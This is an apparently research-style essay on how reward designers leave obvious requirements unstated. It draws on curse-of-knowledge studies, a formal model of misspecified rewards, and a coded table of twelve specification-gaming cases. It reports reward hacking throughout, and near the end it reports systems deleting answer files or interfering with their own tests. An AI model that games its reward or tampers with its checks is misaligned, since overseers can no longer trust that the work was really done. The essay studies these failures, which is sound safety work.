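Suppose a reader knows 30 of 100 technical terms. An expert who knows 90 and corrects for two-thirds of the gap will guess that the reader knows 50, which is 20 too many. Someone who knows 60 and corrects equally well will guess 40, which is 10 too many. On this account, experts can misjudge readers more than moderately knowledgeable people do because they start further from what the reader knows, even if they are just as good at taking another person's view.

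If *a* is less than 1, a writer who knows more than the reader can never underestimate them, but the experts in Bromme's study did. Nickerson's account allows for this, since people can also consider which parts of their knowledge are unusual and discount those. If they discount too much, *a* is greater than 1 and they underestimate the reader. The account is therefore harder to refute, because it can explain a mistake in either direction after the fact. But it is still testable. Bromme and colleagues deliberately changed the size of the correction by making the experts feel that their knowledge was exclusive, and the estimates moved in the direction the account predicts.

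Tullis and Feder (2023) offer a rival account. They conclude that people who have learned something misjudge what others know mainly because they lack good cues, not because they start from their own knowledge. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* reports four experiments on how learning affects these judgements. Learning made them less accurate, and getting people to rely less on their own knowledge did not make them more accurate, though it should have if overreliance were the cause. Learning might remove useful cues. Someone who is still struggling with half the terms on a list can tell which ones are hard, but may no longer be able to once all of them come easily.

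The two accounts imply different advice for people who write instructions. If writers adjust too little, reminding them that readers know less than writers assume should help. If writers lack cues, a reminder will make them explain more, but they still won't know where explanation is needed. The second account fits Sato and Matsushima's results fairly well. Thinking about the audience made texts longer in one experiment, and being told to think about it did not make them better in another. It also fits the help-desk experts who explained things customers already understood. The evidence doesn't rule out anchoring, and both could operate in the same person. But it suggests that writers can't fix the problem just by assuming that readers know less.

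### Rereading and watching readers

Authors who check a text by rereading it already have the knowledge it leaves out. Someone who knows which menu to open will read "change the setting" as a complete instruction, because they supply the menu from memory without noticing. Such an omission is harder to spot than an ambiguous phrase, which is at least on the page.

In 1981 Swaney, Janik, Bond and Hayes described a different way to edit, in which readers think aloud as they work through a document and writers use the transcripts to find and revise the places that caused trouble. Schriver (1994), in *What Can Document Designers Learn from Usability Testing?*, reproduces part of one transcript, in which a beginner is reading about the text editor Emacs. The instructions recommend Text mode over Fundamental mode, and the reader asks how to tell which mode the program is in. When they mention that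 a feature is off, "which is what most people want", the reader wonders how to know whether they are like most people. Both questions are about how to recognise a situation, something the surgeons also tended to leave unexplained.

Schriver, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Communications Design Center, had noticed that writers there who had spent years watching readers seemed better at planning a text than those who had spent years editing. To find out whether such experience could be taught, she ran an experiment with 117 students in ten writing classes. Five classes, with 43 students, worked through ten badly written computer lessons. In each lesson, the students marked the passages they thought would confuse a beginner and said why. They then read a transcript of a real beginner thinking aloud and looked for problems they had missed. The teachers gave no feedback during the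 ten lessons. The other 74 students learned about audiences in more usual ways, including role play, critiques of each other's papers and detailed comments from teachers.

Before and after the teaching, all the students predicted where readers would have trouble with short science articles from *Time* and *Newsweek*. To check the predictions, Schriver had 30 first-year students think aloud over each article, and counted a passage as a problem if at least three of them stumbled there. Correct predictions rose by 62% in the transcript classes, from an average of 3.25 to 5.25. In the other classes they fell from 3.04 to 2.46, a change small enough to be due to chance. The transcript classes also got better at telling passages that caused trouble from passages that didn't, so they had not just become more suspicious of everything.

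Schriver also sorted a sample of the students' comments by whether the problem came from something on the page or something missing from it. From this sample, she estimated how many problems of each kind a student reported per article.

| | Missing from the page | On the page |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript classes, before | 0.84 | 3.84 |
| Transcript classes, after | 3.76 | 3.61 |
| Other classes, before | 0.65 | 3.19 |
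| Other classes, after | 0.96 | 2.24 |

At the start, fewer than one in five comments in either group were about something missing. After the lessons, half of the comments in the transcript classes were. Those students still found about as many problems with what was on the page as before, so almost all of their improvement was in noticing omissions. The lessons had used computer instructions, so the skill transferred to a different kind of text.

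The size of the effect is uncertain. The transcript classes had practised the test's task, marking and explaining problems, ten times, and the other classes had not. Part of the gain could come from that practice, and only a group that marked the same ten lessons without seeing the transcripts would show how much. The paper also reports the same two "after" figures, 3.76 and 3.61, when it sorts the comments differently, into problems larger than a sentence and smaller ones. That could be a copying error, but the two ways of sorting may simply overlap, since missing content would usually count as a larger problem.

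More importantly, Schriver's students were checking other people's articles on subjects they didn't know well. They could notice that something was missing partly because they were confused themselves. One of them complained that a passage about the eye needed a diagram. An ophthalmologist who had written that passage would not have had that confusion. None of these experiments had experts reread their own instructions, but the closest comparisons are discouraging. Traxler and Gernsbacher's writers improved their own descriptions only after hearing how readers had done or trying the reader's task, and Warren's proofreaders missed more after a short lesson on the subject.

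Rereading can still find many faults. Even before training, Schriver's students reported more than three problems per article with what was on the page. Finding these faults may give authors false confidence, because someone who rereads instructions and fixes several clumsy sentences has good reason to feel that the check worked, even if a step is still missing.

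## Why does an omission do more damage in a reward function than in a lesson?

A student who reaches a missing step in a lesson usually guesses, asks someone or gets stuck. That can do real harm, as in the electronics experiment, where the students with the better-trained teachers made three times as many mistakes. But students also have common sense, and they stop once the circuit works. A system that learns only from a reward function has no other information about what its designer wants, and training keeps changing its behaviour as long as the reward can rise. Language models are a partial exception, because they learn a lot of common sense from human text before they are trained on rewards.

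### What people add to a contract

Contracts between people have gaps too. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Courts and custom supply those terms, and both sides know this when they sign. The worker who walks round a vase while moving boxes also relies on law and custom to fill the gaps, because they can predict that others would blame them or charge them for breaking it.

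Adding the missing rule to the contract might not be enough, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the vase doesn't matter. If the patients believe that breaking a sacred vase will anger the gods and slow their recovery, it matters again. Human movers can usually work out when the rule applies without being told.

Common sense doesn't always protect people from a badly written incentive, though. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite 1991 work by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom on jobs where an employer can measure only some of the tasks. Paying teachers by their students' test scores encourages them to spend less time on things like creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. The teachers know that creative problem-solving matters, but their time is limited and they are paid only for test scores.

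### One missing attribute is enough

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this competition for resources. A person values several attributes of the world but gives a system a reward that depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent the person from having unlimited amounts of everything. The system changes the world step by step until the reward can go no higher.

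Suppose a system divides ten units of a resource among three attributes. The true value of a division is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before. The reward counts only the first two square roots. The system starts at (2, 2, 6) and moves units evenly from the third attribute to the other two.

| Division | Reward | True value |
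|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6) | 2.83 | 5.28 |
| (3, 3, 4) | 3.46 | 5.46 |
| (3⅓, 3⅓, 3⅓) | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| (4, 4, 2) | 4.00 | 5.41 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 1) | 4.24 | 5.24 |
| (5, 5, 0) | 4.47 | 4.47 |

True value rises at first because the third attribute began with more than an equal share. It peaks when the division is equal and then falls, while the reward keeps rising, so someone who watched only the reward would see steady progress. Most of the damage comes from moving the last unit, which raises the reward by 0.23 and lowers true value by 0.77. The five units before it lowered true value by only 0.04 in total. A student who had the same incomplete instructions but stopped at (3, 3, 4) because it was good enough would have done well. Even leaving the original division alone would have been better than moving every unit, and the same reasoning favours paying teachers a fixed salary.

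Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles, every attribute the reward omits is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could move a little of the resource behind it to an attribute the reward includes and earn a higher reward, so it wouldn't have settled. This holds however much the person values the omitted attribute and however many attributes the reward includes. A reward that names 99 attributes out of 100 still drives the last one to its minimum, whereas a surgeon who mentions 99 steps out of 100 has given a very good lesson.

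A minimum need not be a disaster. In the square-root example, true value can't fall below 4.47 once the reward is at its highest. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no such limit:

- More of any attribute raises true value and uses up resources.
- The reward leaves out at least one attribute and rises with each attribute it includes.
- For every level of true value, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or makes things worse than that level.
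- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, complete optimisation eventually takes the person below any given level of true value, however bad. The compactness condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee. The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. As an attribute grows, each further unit of resource spent on it adds less value, so the trade eventually stops being worthwhile.

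With natural logarithms in place of the square roots, the starting point (2, 2, 6) is worth 3.18. True value drops to −1.39 when only 0.01 units of the third attribute remain, and to −5.99 when 0.0001 units remain. It keeps falling as the third attribute approaches zero, because the other two can't gain enough to make up for the loss. So the damage from an omission depends on how much value is lost as the missing attribute runs out. Leaving out neat formatting probably does little harm, but leaving out a prohibition that no competent person would break could do a great deal, since people take such rules for granted partly because the consequences of breaking them are so obvious.

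Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space. In the simulation, overall value rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. This happens whichever two attributes the designers reward. The simulation uses invented equations, not measurements of a real website.

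The theorems also rely on strong assumptions. If an omitted attribute doesn't compete with anything in the reward, raising the reward doesn't require reducing that attribute. Real training usually stops before it reaches the highest possible reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting optimisation to reduce the risk from a bad objective. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the reward doesn't show when true value has peaked. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues) calls a reward "unhackable" if raising it can never lower true value. The reward in the square-root example fails this test as soon as the system passes the equal division, although the paper notes that leaving terms out might intuitively seem a way to get an unhackable reward.

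A teacher can also correct a lesson while giving it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular changes to the reward can guarantee improvement if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The person should reward whichever attributes currently add the most value per unit of resource. In the square-root example, the person would reward the first two attributes at the start, then stop or change the reward once the resources are divided equally. But the person has to notice that the third attribute is falling, and someone who forgot about it when writing the reward may also forget to check it.

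### Right in the designer's model, wrong in the system's

The person in that model can't list everything they value, but they aren't wrong about how the world works. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework, Expectation Alignment, the designer may be wrong about that. The designer has one model of the task and the system operates in another, so the same reward can produce the behaviour the designer wants in the first model and something else in the second.

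In this framework, an expectation limits how often the system should be in certain states. "Never enter the square with the vase" sets the frequency for that square to zero, and "reach the far wall" requires a frequency above zero. A reward is misspecified if the policies the designer imagines meet every expectation, but an optimal policy in the system's model violates one.

Under the definition, a blind spot could enter when a designer fails to imagine some of the policies a robot might choose. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for moving boxes and imagines it behaving like a human mover. Every policy the designer thinks of leaves the vase intact, so the reward seems sufficient. But in the robot's surroundings, a policy that goes straight through the vase earns at least as much. The designer may make this mistake even while knowing exactly where the vase is.

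Mechergui and Sreedharan's general definition allows for that mistake, but the method they test does not. It assumes that the designer correctly works out every optimal policy in their own model, and that the system knows this model. The tests therefore cover designers with a wrong map of the world, such as one who doesn't know about a movable walkway, but not designers who know the map and credit the robot with common sense it lacks.

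The framework's first theorem is that sometimes no single reward works in both models. Its proof uses the robot whose supervisor mistakes each switch for the other, so only a reward that favours the unsafe switch looks right to the supervisor.

This proof depends on what the supervisor can reward. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's notation, a reward depends on a state and the action taken there, and the robot takes no actions once it reaches an end state. The supervisor can therefore reward only pressing a switch. If they could give one point for arriving in the safe state, that reward would be right in both models, and the robot would find the correct switch itself. The example therefore partly supports rewarding outcomes instead of methods.

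The theorem matters for attempts to repair a reward that has already been written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence about the designer's true objective, but Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that there may be no single true reward to recover. Instead, the designer's expectations carry over from one model to the other.

### Experts who rewarded the wrong thing

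Neither framework shows how often designers leave things out. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners about how they write rewards. For their most recent reward, 22 had used trial and error, training a system, looking at the result, changing the reward and trying again. Seven had seen the system exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it.

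Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to train a simulated agent on a task called Hungry-Thirsty. The agent lives on a small grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward function of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

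A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise was correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added guidance, such as points for not being thirsty, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid.

One participant, P23, gave −0.05 points per step for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking therefore earns about 0.5 points per step without ever eating, even though the ordering seems sensible. When the food is three steps away, the agent has a 73% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty. A rough calculation gives an average of about 0.67 points per step for going back and forth between food and water, which is better than staying at the water. When the food is nine steps away,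 the chance falls to 39% and the average to about 0.41, so staying at the water is better. Consistent with this, Booth and colleagues found that the reward worked when the food was near but not when it was in the opposite corner.

P23 chose the wrong weights. P23 couldn't have left out an attribute, because the four numbers covered every combination of hunger and thirst. During the session, P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water instead of looking for food. Since P23 could put the relevant knowledge into words, automated knowledge is an unlikely explanation for P23's mistake.

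Most of the others made a similar mistake. Booth and colleagues report that 83% chose their numbers by judging how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. Anyone who has studied reinforcement learning (training by reward) knows that the algorithm adds up rewards. Yet most participants wrote the numbers as if each would be treated as a separate judgement, much as a writer might misjudge an audience. Expertise probably isn't the cause, because Knox and Stone had already found the same habit in people with no expertise who trained systems by giving feedback.

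*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes this kind of error more generally. In its main example, the reward function gives a few points for an intermediate goal and many for the final one. Reaching the final goal sends the agent back to an ordinary state for a long time, so it can earn more on average by staying at the intermediate goal. The problem comes from the points the designer added for the intermediate goal, so a search for missing criteria would not find it.

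Booth and colleagues also found that designers overfit rewards to the algorithm they were using. In a separate computer experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did the task. They then changed how strongly the algorithm discounted later rewards, and the new ranking had almost no relation to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07). A reward that does well in careful testing could therefore still fail under different settings.

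Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 (68%) had overfit. In one striking case, when a standard algorithm trained on an earlier reward from participant P20, the agent was not hungry for an average of about 28 of the 200 steps in each training episode. With the same algorithm and the reward P20 submitted, the average was 0.2. But the 68% figure uses a generous definition of overfitting, which includes anyone who had tried another reward that did better by just four steps per episode with any of three standard algorithms. With several rewards and three algorithms to compare, some participants would probably meet that definition by bad luck.

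The study covers one small task, and its "experts" included seven undergraduates. Passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. The results show that people with training in the subject often write bad rewards, but not whether they write worse ones than beginners or would leave out attributes in a task that had more of them.

### Driving rewards that make crashing worthwhile

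Driving is a better test for omissions because a driving reward has so much to cover. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined ten of the rewards in detail. They think a good reward might need to account for progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone else.

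One of Knox and colleagues' checks compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the car to stay parked, but seven of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation gave the crash a higher total. (One of the seven was for a racing game, where crashing matters less.) Designers can find a mistake this way even when they can't list everything they care about, because they only have to compare two outcomes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) presents a metric for this kind of agreement between people and rewards, though the metric can mislead if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

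Five of the seven rewards explicitly penalised crashes, but the penalties were too small. A 2019 reward by Min and colleagues, for example, took away 10 points for a collision and awarded up to 1 point per time step for speed. Ten steps at full speed therefore offset a crash, as did overtaking 20 cars at half a point each.

The two rewards that passed the check weren't safe either. One, by Isele and colleagues, gave 1 point for getting through an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. A car that waited out the 20-second limit would lose 1 point. Ignoring the small time penalties, a car that crashed on 2 of every 11 trips would average the same, because (9 × 1 − 2 × 10) ÷ 11 = −1. Knox and colleagues compared the crash rate each reward allowed with estimates for human drivers. All nine rewards allowed a crash rate at least as high as that of a legally drunk 16- or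 17-year-old.

The designers surely knew that crashing is worse than staying parked. One possible explanation for the small crash penalties is that heavy ones can make learning harder. Early in training the car crashes constantly, so a system that loses many points per crash may learn never to move. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues used trial and error, adjusting weights or attributes until the system learned to drive acceptably. Designers may have kept small penalties because training worked with them. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

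The ten rewards that Knox and colleagues list in detail all leave out fuel and wear on the car, and few deal directly with passengers' comfort. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward for progress alone can produce sharp acceleration and jerky driving. But someone training a car in a simulator may leave out fuel on purpose, because the simulated car doesn't need any. We can't tell from the lists alone whether the designers forgot these things or decided that they didn't matter for the experiment.

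Rules that the designers included are better evidence of something like a blind spot. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward encouraged particular ways of driving as well as good outcomes. Some penalised leaving the centre of the lane, and others penalised changing lanes or steering away from straight ahead. Drivers follow rules like these most of the time, but they know when to break them. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The designers wrote down the rule and left out its exceptions, just as surgeons tended to mention an action without explaining the judgement behind it. Still, a designer who wanted to speed up learning might have known about the exceptions and left them out to keep the reward simple.

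*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, gives a clearer example of an omission. It shows that a simulated humanoid can earn a high score on published rewards for walking and crawling without moving as a person would. Nine of the 67 policies trained for the humanoid benchmark earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of the training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, which earned similar scores by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place. Nobody teaching a person to walk would think to mention which way to face. The only two raters were co-authors of the paper, but few other people would call these movements walking.

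In another of their tests, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the published main reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It did badly on the benchmark's separate score for human preferences. The benchmark's designers had evidently thought about what patients would want, but a system could do well on the main reward without meeting those preferences.

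## How many recorded cases of specification gaming come from knowledge left unstated?

The studies of driving and humanoid rewards examined a few sets of rewards closely, while other researchers have collected failures from across the field. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) reported gathering around 60 examples. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* contains 32 anecdotes, not all of them failures, from people who evolve programs, robots and designs by keeping whichever variants score best. Of twelve cases from the two collections, between four and nine came from knowledge that somebody had and didn't write down. The range is wide because designers often knew the missing rule but wrongly believed that something else already enforced it.

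### Telling an omission from other mistakes

A vague enough sentence turns any failure into an omission, since "do what I meant" would have prevented all of them. The missing sentence therefore has to be specific enough for someone to check whether the system obeyed it, and somebody must have known it before the system ran. Even then, a case counts as unstated knowledge below only if none of these explains it better:

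- The designer knew that the score was a poor stand-in and used it anyway.
- The designer had missed or misunderstood a fact about the software, the game or the experiment.
- The score recorded a success that hadn't happened.

In the remaining cases, the score correctly measured one thing the designer wanted but left out another. For example, the empty list that GenProg returned was sorted, but it lacked the original items. By contrast, the tall towers that scored well for jumping hadn't jumped at all, so their score was a bad measure of jumping.

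The cases were coded for this report from accounts that are often only a paragraph long. No second coder has checked the coding. The colonoscopy study had the same weakness.

### Falling creatures and heaps of rock

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, whose bodies and control systems changed together. He scored movement on land by a creature's average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some turned somersaults to keep going. Height raised the score because a rigid pole that topples moves its middle sideways by about half its length, so a pole twice as tall travels roughly twice as far.

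The rule "speed gained by toppling from the starting position doesn't count" would have prevented this. Sims added the equivalent by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed. He must already have known that tall things fall and that falling isn't walking. But people who score dogs or humans on speed never need this rule, because neither can grow taller to score higher.

The programmer who wrote *Genetic Robots* left out the same rule. The goal was a robot whose muscles worked together to pull it along, and the score measured how well it crossed a room. The program evolved one tall stick that fell over. Two people independently forgot the same thing, so asking a second author to fill the first one's gaps may not help much. But two cases can't show how common the omission is, because people who remembered the rule had no failure to report.

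A case from geophysics required more specialised knowledge. Marc Schoenauer described an attempt to work out what lies underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The experimenters scored possible layouts by a standard criterion in geology, based on how the waves align. The high scores delighted them until an expert saw that the layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. According to the published account, nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" would accept them.

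A geologist could have supplied a rule such as "rock mostly lies in continuous layers", although recognising an absurd layout may be easier than writing a rule that excludes every absurd layout. The experimenters apparently didn't see the problem. Geologists presumably used the criterion to compare layouts that other geologists had proposed, and no geologist would propose a heap of loose blocks. The missing rule did no harm until somebody used the criterion to steer an automatic search. Of the twelve cases, this is the closest to an expert blind spot in the strict sense, because the missing knowledge belonged to specialists.

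### A flipped block and a boat that never finished

Krakovna and colleagues also treat the block-stacking arm as a case of omission. The designers wanted the arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm turned the red block over, which raised the underside without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the top of the red block to be above its underside, and the underside to line up with the top of the blue block. Anyone who has played with Lego knows these requirements, but few people would think to state them.

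The original paper, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), gives a different explanation. The team split the task into stages, with 0.125 points for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it, so the specification did include stacking. They added the smaller rewards because an arm that earned points only for stacking never learned the full task. They counted a brick at least 3 cm above the table as grasped, reasoning that it could be there only if the arm was holding it. While the team was designing these rewards, the arm flipped the brick because the grasping reward used "the wrong reference point on the brick", so the error was in how the designers measured a grasp.

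Krakovna and several co-authors worked at DeepMind, as Popov's team did, so they may have known details that the paper leaves out. But the two accounts lead to different codings of the same event, because the designers forgot to mention something obvious according to the shorter account and made a technical slip according to the original. Most of the other cases have only a short account, and some of those might also be coded differently based on the original.

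Popov and colleagues also mention that the arm sometimes learned a grasp unsuitable for stacking, a failure that fits the blind-spot claim better. People who pick up a brick to stack it leave the underside free, usually without thinking about it. The reward covered whether the arm held the brick but not how, much as the surgeons named steps without explaining how to do them. Krakovna and colleagues describe the flip but not the bad grip, perhaps because the flip is more entertaining.

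The best-known case is the boat in CoastRunners, a racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

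OpenAI's researchers certainly knew that the boat had to finish the race, but they left this unstated and wrongly assumed that the game's score already reflected it. If somebody had asked them beforehand whether the boat had to finish, they would probably have said yes and added that the score covered it. A better question would have been whether a player could score well without finishing, which is similar to Weimer's question about whether an empty program could pass the tests.

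The game's makers designed the points for people, who already want to win the race. The sorting tests were written for human coders, and the seismic criterion was probably written for geologists. All three scoring rules were good enough for people but failed once somebody applied them to a system without human common sense. This differs from an expert misjudging a reader, because whoever wrote each rule may have judged the original readers correctly, and the person who reused it had to notice that the reader had changed.

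### Four of twelve, or nine

The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object is a clear measurement failure. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems on non-experts' preferences between pairs of short clips. One robot hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. The raters already wanted a real grasp but couldn't judge depth. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines that made depth visible.

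Four other cases depended on facts that the designers had missed:

- In an experiment on learning, simulated animals had to find out which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers always presented food and poison in turn, so networks evolved that ignored the objects and simply alternated between eating and not eating.
- A simulated robot that should have learned to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues blame incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics.
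- Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied such enormous force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the score treated as a perfectly gentle stop.
- A system playing the Atari game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves after which the platforms blinked and the points kept coming. This raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

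The table also includes the thick lens and the carbon atoms from the evolution anecdotes. "Known beforehand" means the designer or an expert in the field could probably have written the missing rule before the system ran.

| Case | Missing rule | Cause | Known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures that fell over | Speed from toppling doesn't count | Unstated knowledge | Yes |
| Empty list | The output contains the original items | Unstated knowledge | Yes |
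| Lens over 20 metres thick | The lens has a practical size | Unstated knowledge | Yes |
| Heaps of rock | Rock mostly lies in layers | Unstated knowledge | Yes, by geologists |
| Carbon atoms at one point | No two atoms share a place | Poor measure | Yes |
| Flipped block | The hand holds the block | Poor measure | Yes |
| Apparent grasp | None | Poor measure | – |
| Circling boat | The boat finishes the race | False belief | Yes |
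| Eating by turns | Food and poison come in random order | Missed fact | Yes |
| Sliding walker | The robot moves on its feet | False belief | Yes |
| Aircraft brakes | A force too big to store isn't zero | Missed fact | No |
| Q\*bert | Blinking platforms earn nothing | Missed fact | No |

Under the strict rule, four of the twelve cases come from unstated knowledge. If the only test is whether somebody could have written the missing rule beforehand, the number rises to nine. In the five added cases, the designers probably knew the rule but thought the score, the simulator or the experiment already covered it. The physicists, for instance, relied on their energy model to keep the atoms apart.

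Some people would call all nine cases blind spots, but the definition matters less than what would have fixed them. Asking the designers what they took for granted might have revealed all nine rules. For the creatures, the lens and the sorting program, that could have been enough. For the boat, someone would also have had to check whether the score enforced the rule, because the designers would have said it did.

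Either way, little of the missing knowledge was expert knowledge. A child could say that falling over isn't walking, that a race has an end and that a sorted list should still contain its original items. Only the case of the rocks clearly required a specialist, though the case of the carbon atoms may have too. If writers start from their own knowledge and adjust too little for the reader, as Nickerson proposed, almost all of them will leave out something that a reader with no common sense needs. So the catalogues support the idea that people leave out what seems obvious, but they provide hardly any evidence that experts leave out more than other people do.

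### Would the rule have looked obvious beforehand?

The column on what people knew beforehand is the most open to hindsight bias, because the accounts were written after the failures and can't show what a designer would have listed in advance. "The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" argues that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise, which seems fair. But surprise only shows that a designer didn't expect the behaviour, not that they lacked the relevant knowledge. Sims, for example, could have been surprised by a falling creature even though he knew that tall things fall.

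The results of each repair are more informative. If only one obvious rule was missing, adding it should have solved the problem, and with Sims's creatures it apparently did. The physicists also added their rule, and atoms stopped sharing a location. But the next results, which had very low energy, broke another law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The rule that no two atoms share a place looks like the only one missing because the search happened to find that gap first, but nobody knows how many more rules the model needed.

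Charles Ofria had a similar experience when he tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied faster than its parent, but the programs eventually sped up anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. Ofria then varied the inputs to match normal conditions, which would have seemed a complete solution based on the first failure alone. This time, some programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped them up. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still benefit afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speed along each family line and removing programs that copied faster than their ancestors.

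Hindsight also affects which assumptions people call knowledge. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground, but in simulation it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. If an interviewer had asked beforehand, the researchers might well have agreed that a walking robot stays the right way up. That rule would have excluded a gait that worked.

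The researchers had left an assumption unstated, just as Sims had, but breaking it did no harm. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block on a spectrum with Move 37, a surprising move that proved pivotal in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. They concede that they have no objective way to separate the bad surprises from the good ones. This is a problem for anyone who wants to write down everything a designer takes for granted, because some of those assumptions will be wrong or needlessly restrictive.

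### Failures that nobody writes up

The counts of four and nine out of twelve don't show how often omissions cause failures in general, because they come from selected cases. The evolution anecdotes came from a request for stories on mailing lists, and the editors chose from 90 submissions to make what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna and colleagues combined existing lists with examples that other researchers sent in. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post introducing a master list of such cases, limits the list to clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely suboptimal.

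That limit probably removes many omissions. If a travel rubric lacks a visa criterion, the model's answers get a little worse for some travellers, and nobody reports the failure. OpenAI's post on human preferences describes a similar case, in which researchers spent two hours writing a reward to make a simulated robot do a backflip. The formula multiplied backward rotation by a factor that included height and backward movement, and had no term for the landing. The robot did a backflip, but the researchers found it much less elegant than one they got from less than an hour of a person choosing between clips. They could recognise a good backflip more easily than they could write down what makes it good, which is close to Polanyi's tacit knowledge. The list would exclude this case because it isn't a hack.

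Software tests provide another example. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes, ran an AI agent on a small set of real programming tasks. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) notes that the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. The reviewers evidently wanted things that the tests didn't check, and this gap matters even if nobody cheats. Some of those things may have seemed too obvious to test, and others may have been too hard to test automatically.

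Selective reporting could distort the proportions. Suppose omissions cause half of all failures, but people report only one in 50 of these, compared with one in 10 of the rest. Omissions would then make up a sixth of the catalogue. Selective reporting could also make omissions look more common than they are, because people remember absurd results such as a 20-metre lens, and these results are absurd because they break a rule that everyone takes for granted.

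None of the twelve cases is a knowing compromise, almost certainly because of selection. Designers who choose a measure for convenience and get the poor results they expected have no surprise to report. Yet according to OpenAI's post on the boat, researchers often end up with imperfect measures because these are easy to use, and the small crash penalties in the driving rewards may have been compromises of this kind.

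### Models that know the rule

None of the systems in the table had any representation of what its designer wanted. Neither did an evolved program in another experiment, which deleted the files containing the correct answers. With those files gone, the test gave every program a perfect score. Language models sometimes interfere with their tests too, but they can predict that the user would object. Their interference is the strongest evidence against treating specification gaming as mainly a problem of unstated knowledge.

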